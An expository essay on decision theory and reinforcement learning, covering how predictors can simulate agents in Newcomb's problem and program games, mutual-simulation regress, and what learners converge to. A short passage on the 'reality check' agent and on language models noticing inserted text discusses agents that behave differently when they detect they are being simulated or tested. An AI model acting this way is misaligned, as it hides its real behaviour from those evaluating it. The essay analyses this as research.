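# Predictors that simulate an agent, and agents that simulate their predictor

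## How a predictor can work by running the agent, and why mutual simulation never ends

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, a predictor is the part of an agent's environment that forecasts what the agent will do and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. Philosophers have discussed such predictors since the 1960s, usually without saying how one would work. If the agent is a program, a predictor with a copy of it can find out what it will do by running it. But if the agent can also run the predictor, and each runs the other before deciding, neither ever returns an answer.

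The agent here is a policy, a rule (such as a trained network) that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in an environment, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the rewards from many rollouts. The usual theory assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats policy-dependent environments as a challenge to that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an ordinary example of such an environment, in which a self-driving car has a reputation for timidity. Other drivers cut it off because of how it generally drives, regardless of how it drives that day.

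The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left it empty otherwise.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
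|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted. But if the predictor is reliable, the agents who leave with a million dollars are the ones who take one box.

### A forecast by function call

When the agent is a program, its predictor can be a single line.

```
predictor():
    return policy("two boxes on the table")

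environment():
    forecast = predictor()
    if forecast is "one box": put $1,000,000 in the opaque box
    action = policy("two boxes on the table")
    pay out according to action
```

The environment runs the policy twice on the same observation, once to decide whether to fill the box and once to choose the agent's actual action. If the policy is deterministic, the prediction is always right. If the policy randomises, both runs have the same action probabilities but may produce different actions. Aaronson calculated in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that if a policy one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the policy earns $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p = 1, so randomising earns less on average than always one-boxing.

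This design is attractive because the designer can forecast the agent's action without a theory of what its policy values or how it chooses. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation still works on a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything about the network. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that a language model can be viewed as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. On that view, a predictor can simulate a language model too. Bell and colleagues note that when nobody can read the exact action probabilities off the code, one can always estimate them by running the policy repeatedly.

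The method works only if the copy receives inputs that the policy cannot tell from real ones. Otherwise, the policy could take one box whenever it detects a test and both boxes when the money is real. Kovarik and colleagues assume this condition holds and admit that the assumption can be problematic.

Aaronson made the stronger claim that a reliable predictor has to be a copy of the agent. He argued that an agent could base its choice on anything in its mind. In his example, the agent counts the letters in a few words from a childhood memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. He reasoned that anything able to predict that choice could predict everything else about the agent. A commenter replied that the predictor only has to predict which boxes the agent takes, and that a copy of a small part of the brain might be enough. The reply seems correct for ordinary agents, whose habits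 make their choices predictable. The function-call design works either way, because the predictor has access to the agent's whole policy.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) builds a general framework on the same idea. Its environments can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what the agent would hypothetically do.

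### Two programs that forecast each other

In Newcomb's problem only the predictor has an obvious reason to simulate, but in a game between two programs both players do. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Caspar Oesterheld described to Daniel Filan in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), each player either gains $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Two cooperators get $3 each, and two defectors get $1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $4, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own money both defect, even though each would get more if both cooperated.

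In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. The idea goes back to a 1984 paper by McAfee, and others reinvented it more than once before Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The early papers solved the prisoner's dilemma with the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets $3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that comparing code in this way can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as they could be against opponents trying to punish them.

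The weakness is that the program responds to the other program's text rather than its behaviour. An extra space in one copy, or a rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", is enough to turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Players who can agree on the code beforehand may not mind, but people who write their programs independently will almost never produce identical files.

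The natural fix seems to be a program that runs the opponent's program and then does whatever it did. Differences in spacing no longer matter, and the opponent has a reason to cooperate, since an unconditional cooperator gets $3 against this program and an unconditional defector gets $1. This works well as long as only one side simulates. Oesterheld told Filan that if both players submit this program, the programs loop forever. In the formal definition that Cooper and colleagues use, programs that fail to halt against each other have no outcome and no payoff.

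### The simulation regress

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem once the policy calls the predictor.

```
predictor():
    return policy("two boxes on the table")

policy(observation):
    forecast = predictor()
    if forecast is "one box": return "one box"
    else: return "both boxes"
```

Following the calls from the top gives this:

```
environment calls predictor
  predictor calls policy
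    policy calls predictor
      predictor calls policy
        policy calls predictor
          ...
```

The policy cannot reach its "if" until the predictor answers, and the predictor cannot answer until the policy returns, so no call reaches its second step. On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the program eventually runs out of memory and crashes. A commenter in the forum thread *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* observed that the predictor could not even make its offer, because it would still be simulating.

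This policy has two consistent outcomes. The agent does what the predictor forecasts, so a forecast of "one box" would be correct, and so would a forecast of "both boxes", but the computation never reaches either. Replacing the last two lines with a rule that always defies the forecast would remove both consistent outcomes but leave the trace of calls unchanged. On the forum LessWrong, Slimepriestess described a toy agent of this general type, whose choice of boxes depends on its own prediction of what the predictor has done, and found that under certain conditions it never halts.

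If a policy never runs the predictor, the predictor can simulate it without starting an infinite regress. The predictor calls the policy, the policy returns an action, and the forecast takes one extra run of the policy. This is true even if the policy has a full description of the predictor.

Another regress in Newcomb's problem is easy to confuse with this one. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can finish describing the problem. The agent must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes the agent will take in certain circumstances. Those circumstances include the agent's having that same belief, so describing them requires describing the belief again, and so on without end. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that no one understands the problem well enough to solve it. Whether or not their argument holds for human choosers, the programs above are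 a complete description in a few lines, because a program can refer to itself by name, but their execution never ends.

### Running time and undecidability

Two programs cannot each contain a completed run of the other, however cleverly they are written. Suppose the policy takes A steps from call to answer and the predictor takes P. The policy's run contains a full run of the predictor plus at least one step of its own, so A ≥ P + 1. The predictor's run likewise contains a full run of the policy, so P ≥ A + 1. Together these give A ≥ A + 2, which no finite number satisfies. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it changes only how long each step takes.

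The argument that mutual simulation never ends rests on two premises. The first is that a simulation takes at least as many steps as the thing it simulates. The second is that the inner call is the same computation as the outer one, with the same code and inputs. Both programs can finish only if at least one of these premises fails. A counter or a random draw can make the inner call differ from the outer one, so that at some depth a program answers without simulating any further. A program can also get its answer without a full run, for example from a saved result or a proof.

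Mutual simulation never ends, and this is compatible with a theorem about self-simulation. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer can, under suitable assumptions, calculate the state of its entire universe, itself included, at a chosen future time. The calculation always finishes strictly later than the moment it describes, which is how Wolpert answers the worry about an endless series of computers inside computers. If the computer finished at that very moment, its memory would have to hold a description of the whole universe, of which that memory is only a part, so the description would be longer than itself. The computer can therefore reproduce an earlier stage of its own run, but never a run that includes its own finished answer, and mutual simulation requires that answer.

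This regress is different from the halting problem, Turing's result that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. It is easy to see that the two programs in the regress never return. Undecidability also does not prevent a predictor from forecasting one given policy. A network that performs a fixed number of operations always halts, so the predictor can run it to find its output.

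Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, treats undecidability and running time separately. He first shows that no general method can tell what every decision-maker will decide, or whether it will decide at all. He then sets a deadline and counts a failure to answer in time as "no". This makes the question computable, but any general method for answering it must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. To prove this, Lloyd supposes that a method always meets the deadline and uses it to build a program that applies the method to its own code and returns the opposite answer. That program would also meet the deadline, and the method would be wrong about it.

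This is good support for the premise that simulation offers no shortcut, but the result applies to methods that must work on every program. Particular agents can be much easier to predict. For example, Lloyd says that for years his wife knew what he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe while he was still studying the menu.

### When a trained agent could run its predictor

Most trained policies cannot start the loop. A small network that turns an observation into an action in one pass cannot call other programs. But an agent that can execute code and access the environment's source files can run the predictor directly. If it does, the copy inside the predictor, given the same files and the same policy, will run the predictor too.

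An agent may not even need the files if it can call a copy of its own model, as systems that delegate work to sub-agents do. When the predictor is just a copy of the policy, the agent can run the predictor by giving another copy the same situation. If every copy consults a further copy before it answers, the regress returns.

An agent can also reason approximately about the predictor without running any simulation, and this need not loop. For example, the agent can conclude, "The environment probably runs a copy of me, so it will have forecast whatever I settle on," and stop there. This conclusion may be wrong, and it lacks the guarantee an exact run would give, but Newcomb's problem hardly requires that guarantee. Given the size of the prize, one-boxing is the better policy on average even if the predictor is right only somewhat more often than not.

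### What a design has to get right

If the purpose is to train an agent, stopping the regress is not enough, because the predictor also affects what the agent learns. The agent faces two kinds of incentive. The policy-level incentive is how expected reward changes when the whole policy changes and the predictions change with it. With a function-call predictor, the predictions change automatically, since new weights alter both the copy that fills the box and the copy that chooses. The action-level incentive is how reward differs between actions while the prediction stays fixed, and many learning rules respond to this one. Bell and colleagues show that the two incentives favor opposite choices in Newcomb's problem.

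Any design raises three questions: whether the computation ends, how much computation it needs, and what behaviour it rewards. The amount of computation can decide whether a design is usable. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) studies games in which a payoff shrinks the longer a player's machine computes. There, simulating the opponent in the ordinary way, on a general-purpose machine with a clock, takes so long that it reduces the payoff, so the proof has to build the opponent's machine directly into the player's own. The program that cooperates only with its exact copy always finishes and needs only one comparison of two texts, but it rewards submitting the same file, down to the last space.

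## A Newcomb environment that runs a parallel copy of the learner

The function-call predictor described above runs a fixed policy. A learning agent's policy changes as it receives rewards, so its predictor needs a copy that changes along with it. Alexander and colleagues published working code for environments of this kind in 2021, including one for Newcomb's problem.

### Environments that take the agent as an input

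Formally, an agent is a function π from a history to an action. The history x₁y₁…xₙ alternates percepts x (a reward and an observation) with the agent's earlier actions y. An ordinary environment is a function μ that maps the history so far, including the latest action, to the next percept:

xₙ₊₁ = μ(x₁y₁…xₙyₙ)

An extended environment has the agent itself as a further argument:

xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ)

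Since μ contains π, it can evaluate π on any history, including histories that never happen. This makes extended environments broader than the decision processes that Bell and colleagues study. Those processes can depend on how the agent would act if its latest observation were different, but not on what it would do just after an action it never takes.

As a result, two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards. Suppose the environment pays 1 at the start if the agent would take action a when given a history in which it took action b. One agent always takes a. Another takes a except on that history, where it takes b. Neither agent ever takes b in reality, so the history never arises, but the first agent earns 1 and the second earns 0.

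The environment needs a separate copy of the agent because rewinding an ordinary environment would not reset the agent's memory. If the environment sent the agent down one path, recorded what it did, then went back and sent it down another, the agent would still remember the first path.

### The code, step by step

Practical learning agents don't take a whole history as input. They have an `act` method, which returns an action for the current observation, and a `train` method, which updates the agent's memory or network weights after each turn. So Alexander and colleagues pass the environment the agent's class, the template from which a program can create as many fresh, untrained instances as it likes. With the names changed to match the earlier examples, their Newcomb environment is this:

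```
class NewcombEnvironment:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()          # second, untrained instance

    def start(self):
        forecast = self.copy.act(BOXES)
        if forecast == ONE_BOX: self.opaque = 1000000
        else: self.opaque = 0
        return BOXES

    def step(self, action):
        reward = self.opaque
        if action == BOTH_BOXES: reward = reward + 1000
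        self.copy.train(BOXES, action, reward, BOXES)
        self.start()                 # fill the box for the next turn
        return reward, BOXES
```

The main program creates the real agent from the same class and runs this loop:

```
action = agent.act(BOXES)
reward, observation = environment.step(action)
agent.train(BOXES, action, reward, observation)
```

At the start, the environment creates the copy, gets an action from it and fills the opaque box accordingly. The real agent then acts without seeing inside the box. The environment computes the reward, trains the copy on the real agent's action and reward, and calls the copy again to fill the next box. The real agent also trains on the same data, so when it next acts, it has had exactly as much training as the copy had when it predicted that action.

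There is no regress because the agent can't call the environment that calls it. The agent receives only an observation and, during training, a record of the last turn. The copy comes from the same class, so it can't call the environment either.

The overhead is also modest. The program stores two agents instead of one, and each turn takes two calls to `act` and two to `train`, so the computation spent on the agent roughly doubles.

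### Keeping the copy instead of rebuilding it

That figure depends on keeping the copy from turn to turn. Under the formal definition, the environment evaluates the agent on a full history each time, so it would have to create a new instance of a learning agent and retrain it from the beginning. Over 100,000 turns, that would take about five billion training updates, compared with 100,000 for a copy that the environment keeps and trains once per turn. Alexander and colleagues first wrote their library close to the formal definition and found it too slow. Switching to a kept copy worked for 23 of the 25 environments, more than they had expected.

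In the two exceptions, new data belongs before data the copy has already trained on. Reverse History rewards the agent for acting as it would if everything had happened in the opposite order, so each new turn goes at the beginning of the copy's training. The other environment, based on déjà vu, inserts new events in the middle. Most learners end up different if they receive the same data in a different order, so both environments would have to start again with a fresh copy. In Newcomb's problem, each turn goes at the end, so the environment can keep training the same copy.

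### Making the copy match

Two identically trained copies of an agent can act differently if the agent randomises. Alexander and colleagues therefore require agents to be semi-deterministic, which means that any two instances created in the same run of a program and trained identically act identically. The agents may behave differently from one run to the next. A program can meet this requirement by generating a list of random numbers when it starts and having every instance read from the list without changing it.

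Without this property, a forecast can change the behavior it is meant to predict. If instances read and write a shared file, a call to the copy may change what the real agent does next. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, describe a subtler case, in which calls to a policy advance a shared random number generator, so a second call can return a different action even without any training in between. They fix this by giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only during training.

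### Standard learners take one box

Alexander and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning agents "quickly learn" to take only the opaque box in this environment, even though they are not told how it works. The paper gives this result in one sentence and puts the figures in the accompanying library.

The agent learns to one-box because its copy makes the same choices. Suppose the untrained agent takes both boxes. The copy does too, so the opaque box is empty and both instances learn that taking two boxes paid $1,000. When the agent eventually tries taking one box, a semi-deterministic copy does the same on that turn, so the box is full and both learn that taking one box paid $1,000,000. The agent never sees the two outcomes in which the forecast is wrong, and in the outcomes it does see, one-boxing pays a thousand times more. An independent or older copy would not share the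 agent's experiments, so the agent would not learn this.

The learner here plays many times without knowing the rules, and in effect it is learning which of two buttons gives more reward, whereas Nozick's chooser knows about the predictor and chooses once. This therefore doesn't solve the original problem, and Alexander and colleagues don't present it as a solution.

### The Tempting Button

The same learners do badly when the environment runs the copy on a different observation from the one the agent faces. In Tempting Button, another of the 2021 environments, the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. When there is a button, the reward is +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. When there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment checks whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives a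 reward of −1 if so and +1 if not.

An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p, so one that decides by a fair coin flip averages zero.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds, and all four did worse than a coin flip. Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward each action has produced, averaged about −0.45, which by the formula above corresponds to pushing about 95 percent of the time. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, averaged −0.47 (about 97 percent). A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly, averaged −0.50 (nearly 100 percent) and −0.24 (about 74 percent).

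The learners are responding correctly to the data they get. In a room with a button, pushing always earns 2 more than not pushing, so every visit strengthens the habit. The penalty comes in the other rooms, where every action earns the same reward, so the learner has nothing to correct there. The next room doesn't depend on the action either, so planning ahead would not help. Only the copy makes the choice that causes the penalty, and nothing that happens in the copy changes the real agent's weights.

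The action-level incentive is therefore to push, while the policy-level incentive is never to push. In the Newcomb environment, the copy's forecast and the agent's matching action happen in the same turn, so a single reward reflects both. In Tempting Button, the simulated push and the real push happen in different rooms, and the learner would have to work out the connection by considering what it would do if there were a button. A method that scored whole policies over many turns would not need this reasoning, because the policy that never pushes would get the higher total reward.

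### An agent that freezes when its history is wrong

Alexander and colleagues also tried changing the agent. Their "reality check" transformation turns any deterministic agent into one that checks, before acting, whether each action in its history is the one it would have taken. If they all match, it acts as the original agent would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. They describe this as the agent concluding that "since this history is impossible, I must be a simulation".

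In reality the agent's history always consists of its own actions, so the test always passes and the change affects only the results of simulating the agent. Alexander and colleagues prove that the modified agent never freezes outside a simulation unless the original would have, and that it behaves exactly like the original in ordinary environments.

They explain the benefit with an environment that rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. On each turn, the environment compares the agent's action with that of a copy that has the same history except that every reward is zero. This confuses an ordinary learner because the copy's behaviour keeps changing. With the reality check, the copy eventually finds an action in its history that it would not have taken without the rewards, and from then on it repeats its first action. The environment then gives +1 for the agent's first action and −1 for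 anything else, which a Q-learner easily learns from rewards in the usual way.

Alexander and colleagues measured the effect in all 25 environments and in a reversed version of each that pays the opposite rewards, so an agent that ignores its surroundings scores zero.

| Learner | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
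| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

All four improved, PPO by far the most. But the environments are very simple. An agent that takes the first action it has never seen punished for the current observation scored 0.76, more than any of the learners, and the reality check lowered its score to 0.71. Alexander and colleagues added a harder test in the 2022 journal version, combining two of their environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reality check again clearly improved DQN and PPO, over 10,000 episodes and ten repetitions.

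Alexander and colleagues treat these scores as measures of self-reflection, but the scores also point to a risk in designing predictors. The gain comes from behaving differently when a simulation is detectable, so an environment that simulates the agent in impossible situations can end up rewarding it for hiding what it would otherwise do. The experiments show that this trick raises the score, but not that learners discover it, since the researchers built it in by hand. Alexander and colleagues consider an environment that punishes frozen copies to be contrived. That seems too dismissive, because a designer who wanted informative forecasts would have good reason to build one.

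The Newcomb environment avoids the problem because its copy trains on the real agent's actions, so the copy finds nothing wrong in its history. The reality check doesn't help in Tempting Button either, because that environment changes only the latest observation and every earlier action is genuine.

### Later work, including language models

These results are for small learners from 2021, mostly with default settings. Later work has used parts of the design, usually without the running copy. The Newcomb experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the environment the agent's policy directly, as a probability p of one-boxing. The visible box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. A predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1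 − α), so raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) dollars to the expected payoff from the opaque box and gives up the visible dollar. One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, which is where the agent switches. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests how it chooses but not whether it can learn.

With language models, researchers have mostly described the copy in words. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it. Six defected every time at 0% similarity and cooperated every time at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. So many models will act on the idea that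 a copy of them is choosing too, but the experiment tested their responses to a prompt and didn't train any of them against a copy.

There is also evidence that language models have something like the reality check's test without anyone having built it in. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models trained as assistants are much more certain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about seventy billion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models sometimes notice when someone has inserted words into their earlier turns, and often return to their usual answer without saying that anything is wrong. A predictor that invents a history for its copy of a language model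 may therefore forecast how the model behaves when its history looks wrong.

### Giving the agent the environment's code

Everything above assumes that the agent cannot run the environment. If the agent's `act` method creates its own `NewcombEnvironment` to find out what is in the box, the simulation regress returns. Each new environment creates another copy of the agent, which creates another environment, so the first box never gets filled.

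Agents that model their environment without running it face a related difficulty. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it is the best possible Bayesian agent for that class. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside the class, so AIXI's guarantees don't apply there.

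An agent can sometimes run itself without recursing forever. Alexander and Pedersen train computer-game characters to act as if they could not see a certain player. They wrap each learner in code that first erases the player from the observation and calls itself on the result, to find out what the learner would do if the player were absent. The new observation contains no player, so the inner call makes no further call. Newcomb's problem has only one observation, with nothing to erase, so the inner call would be the same as the outer one and the recursion would never end.

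Alexander and Pedersen also prove that the environment could run the copy instead and show the agent the answer, without changing the actions or rewards. In Newcomb's problem, the environment would then tell the agent the forecast. But the copy has to choose before any forecast exists, so it would lack information that the agent has and might choose differently.

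## Stored rollouts as the prediction, and what reinforcement learning then learns

The regress cannot start if the predictor reads the agent's earlier action from a stored rollout instead of running the agent. The predictor then fills the box based on that action.

```
store = ["one box"]          # the designer supplies the first record

predictor():
    return the last action in store

environment():
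    forecast = predictor()
    if forecast is "one box": put $1,000,000 in the opaque box
    action = policy("two boxes on the table")
    add action to store
    pay out according to action
```

If the policy calls `predictor()`, the call returns immediately. The current action may then depend on the previous action, which may depend on the one before it. But each run finished before the next began, and the chain ends at the designer's first record.

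That first record can greatly affect what a policy earns. Under mutual simulation, a policy that copies its forecast never acts. With the store, it repeats the first record forever, earning $1,000,000 a turn if that record is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes". A policy that does the opposite of its forecast alternates between the two choices, earning $1,001,000 on one turn and nothing on the next, an average of $500,500.

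The lookup also takes very little compute, because training already produces the rollouts. A forecast from a parallel copy would need an extra run of the policy. A designer can instead take the forecasts from an older checkpoint, a saved version of the policy's weights, and reuse the same few rollouts many times.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the record describes the agent's past policy. Suppose each forecast is the agent's action from 1,000 turns earlier. An agent that switches from one-boxing to two-boxing gains an extra $1,000 a turn for 1,000 turns before it finds an empty box, and anyone who evaluates it during that time will conclude that the switch was an improvement.

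The record may also come from a different situation. Newcomb's problem has a single observation, so any earlier action can serve as the prediction, but a language model may never have been given the exact prompt before. The predictor then has to use the record for the most similar prompt, and if the policy responds differently to the two prompts, the forecast will be wrong.

The agent can also learn what the stored rollouts contain. If every forecast comes from one frozen checkpoint that one-boxes, the opaque box is always full, no matter how the agent acts or how it is later trained. Two-boxing is then the best policy as well as the best action, and training will teach the agent to two-box. A predictor has to keep updating its records to reward one-boxing.

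### Two derivatives of the same reward

Updating the records lets the agent's policy influence the forecast, but the learning rule may not respond to that influence. Suppose the policy takes one box with probability p, and the forecast is an independent draw from the same policy, such as an action from a very recent rollout. By Aaronson's calculation, the expected reward is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The policy-level incentive is the derivative of this reward with respect to p, which is +999,000.

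We can find the action-level incentive by treating q, the probability that the forecast is "one box", as separate from p. The expected reward is then 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). If q stays fixed, the derivative with respect to p is −1,000. The derivative with respect to q is +1,000,000. Because q changes one-for-one with p, the total derivative with respect to p is the sum of the two, 999,000.

An ordinary policy-gradient method responds only to the −1,000. After each turn it makes the action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. If a single weight θ sets p through a logistic function, the average change in θ is proportional to

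p(1 − p) × (average reward after one-boxing − average reward after two-boxing)

The forecast is an independent draw, so the box is full equally often after either action, and the difference in brackets is −1,000. The learner therefore drifts towards two-boxing, even though one-boxing more often would increase its expected reward, whose slope with respect to θ is 999,000p(1 − p).

The drift is slow at these stakes. At p = 0.5, the contents of the box have a standard deviation of $500,000, so a learner needs about a million turns before a $1,000 difference between the two averages equals one standard error. A short training run could end with almost any policy, so a designer should not conclude much from one that ends in one-boxing.

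The update omits the effect of p on the forecast, but a designer can restore it. If the recorded action is drawn from the current policy, the learner can treat it as a second action of its own and reinforce it with the same reward. The average reward is $1,000,000 higher when the recorded action is one-boxing, so this adds 1,000,000p(1 − p) to the update and gives the total the correct slope. The correction is only approximate for older records, because the current policy did not produce them.

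### Shared exploration noise

Alexander and colleagues ran each learner against a synchronised copy of itself, and these learners did learn to one-box without any such correction. The copy used the same random numbers as the learner, so it experimented whenever the learner did.

Suppose the forecast equals the action the agent actually takes with probability c, and is otherwise an independent draw from the policy. After one-boxing, the box is full with probability c + (1 − c)p. After two-boxing, it is full with probability (1 − c)p. The average advantage of one-boxing is therefore

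1,000,000c − 1,000

This is positive when c exceeds 0.001, regardless of p. Changing c doesn't affect the policy-level incentive, because the box is still full with probability p overall.

| Probability c of a forced match | Action-level advantage of one-boxing | Policy-level derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 | +$999,000 |
| 0.01 | +$9,000 | +$999,000 |
| 1 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |

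A semi-deterministic copy with the same training gives c = 1, where the two incentives coincide. So shared noise is enough to explain the one-boxing that Alexander and colleagues report. Giving the copy its own random numbers, and changing nothing else, would test this explanation directly. A policy-gradient learner should then drift towards two-boxing.

The threshold depends on the stakes. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player either gains $1 or gives the other $3, the advantage of cooperating is 3c − 1, so cooperating is better only when c exceeds one third.

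Many versions of Newcomb's problem guarantee a link between prediction and action by giving the predictor a fixed accuracy for whichever action the agent takes. Bell and colleagues point out that such a problem is an ordinary decision process, in which reward depends on the action alone. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a standard value-based learner on a problem of this kind. An underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak, and its payoff depends on whether a forecast of its partner's choice proves correct. Over 10,000 steps, averaged across 50 runs, the learner repaired the leak when the accuracy was well above 0.75, didn't when it was well below, and chose at random near 0.75, where the expected payoffs are equal. Learners that one-box in experiments like this have solved an easier problem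 than the one a stored rollout poses.

In other games, c affects which policy is best as well as which one the agent learns. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a game in which an agent can pay to take one of two boxes, and the predictor uses a simulation of the agent to decide where to hide $3. It finds that the best policy is to pick a box at random if the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, and to take neither if they can't.

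### Ratifiable policies

Oesterheld had left open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms. He showed in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) that the answer matters when an overseer bases the reward on the payoff it observes, because the agent's way of evaluating actions then determines what the agent does. If the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the payoff, the agent's behavior depends instead on how the overseer evaluates actions. Environments that pay out from the boxes are of the first type.

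Two years later Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse answered the question for a large family of learners. They define a Newcomblike decision process as a decision process in which the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gives a reward of 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and two-boxing always gives 5 more.

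The learners they study are value-based. Such a learner estimates the reward that follows each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. An epsilon-greedy learner picks an action at random a small share of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and chooses less randomly as a "temperature" parameter falls.

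A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that the environment responds to that policy. Suppose a learner settles on one-boxing. The box is then full, so one-boxing pays 10, but an occasional trial of two-boxing pays 15. If the learner keeps experimenting, its estimates will eventually reflect this and it will stop one-boxing. If it settles on two-boxing instead, two-boxing pays 5 and trials of one-boxing pay nothing, so it has no reason to switch.

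The general theorem covers learners that in the limit take only the actions they value most, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner converges to is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They also show that the usual update rules give accurate estimates when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, provided the learner explores forever and uses suitable learning rates.

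Newcomb's problem is therefore an environment where these learners cannot converge to an optimal policy, because the only optimal policy is to always one-box, and that policy isn't ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring can still get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer gathers evidence about two-boxing. In another of the paper's examples, even a learner that stops exploring cannot settle on the best policy. The first action always pays 1 more than the second, but both payoffs are reduced by 100 times the squared difference between the probability of taking the first action and 0.5. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505. No value-based learner can settle there, because a learner following that policy keeps taking both actions and can see that the first pays more.

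Ratifiability is sometimes a good guide. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice. The only ratifiable policy, choosing each city with equal probability, is also the best one. In a symmetric game against an opponent that uses the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when playing it against itself is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

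A continuous process always has at least one ratifiable policy, but learners may not find one. An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on a policy in Death in Damascus, because it never randomises evenly. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and they prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in it. When the policy is near the even mix, the learner's updates push it away on average.

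Bell and colleagues tested learners on a version of Death in Damascus with unequal payoffs, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Softmax learners reliably reached this policy within 5,000 steps as long as the temperature fell slowly enough, based on at least 20,000 runs at each cooling rate. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the agent's own action probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10, neither softmax nor epsilon-greedy learners settled. The epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe that convergence is impossible in this game, but they have not proved it.

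They left policy-gradient methods for later work. The derivation above shows that these methods also move towards two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with an independent forecast.

### Playing against one's own last action

Bell's theorem applies to policies that converge, but a learner can one-box nearly all the time without converging. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in Bell's version of the problem currently prefers one-boxing and values it at about 10. When it explores by two-boxing, it gets 15, so its estimate for two-boxing rises until it passes 10 and the learner switches. The forecast then switches too, and two-boxing yields only 5. The estimate for two-boxing falls back below 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing, which it still values at about 10 because it has hardly tried it in the meantime.

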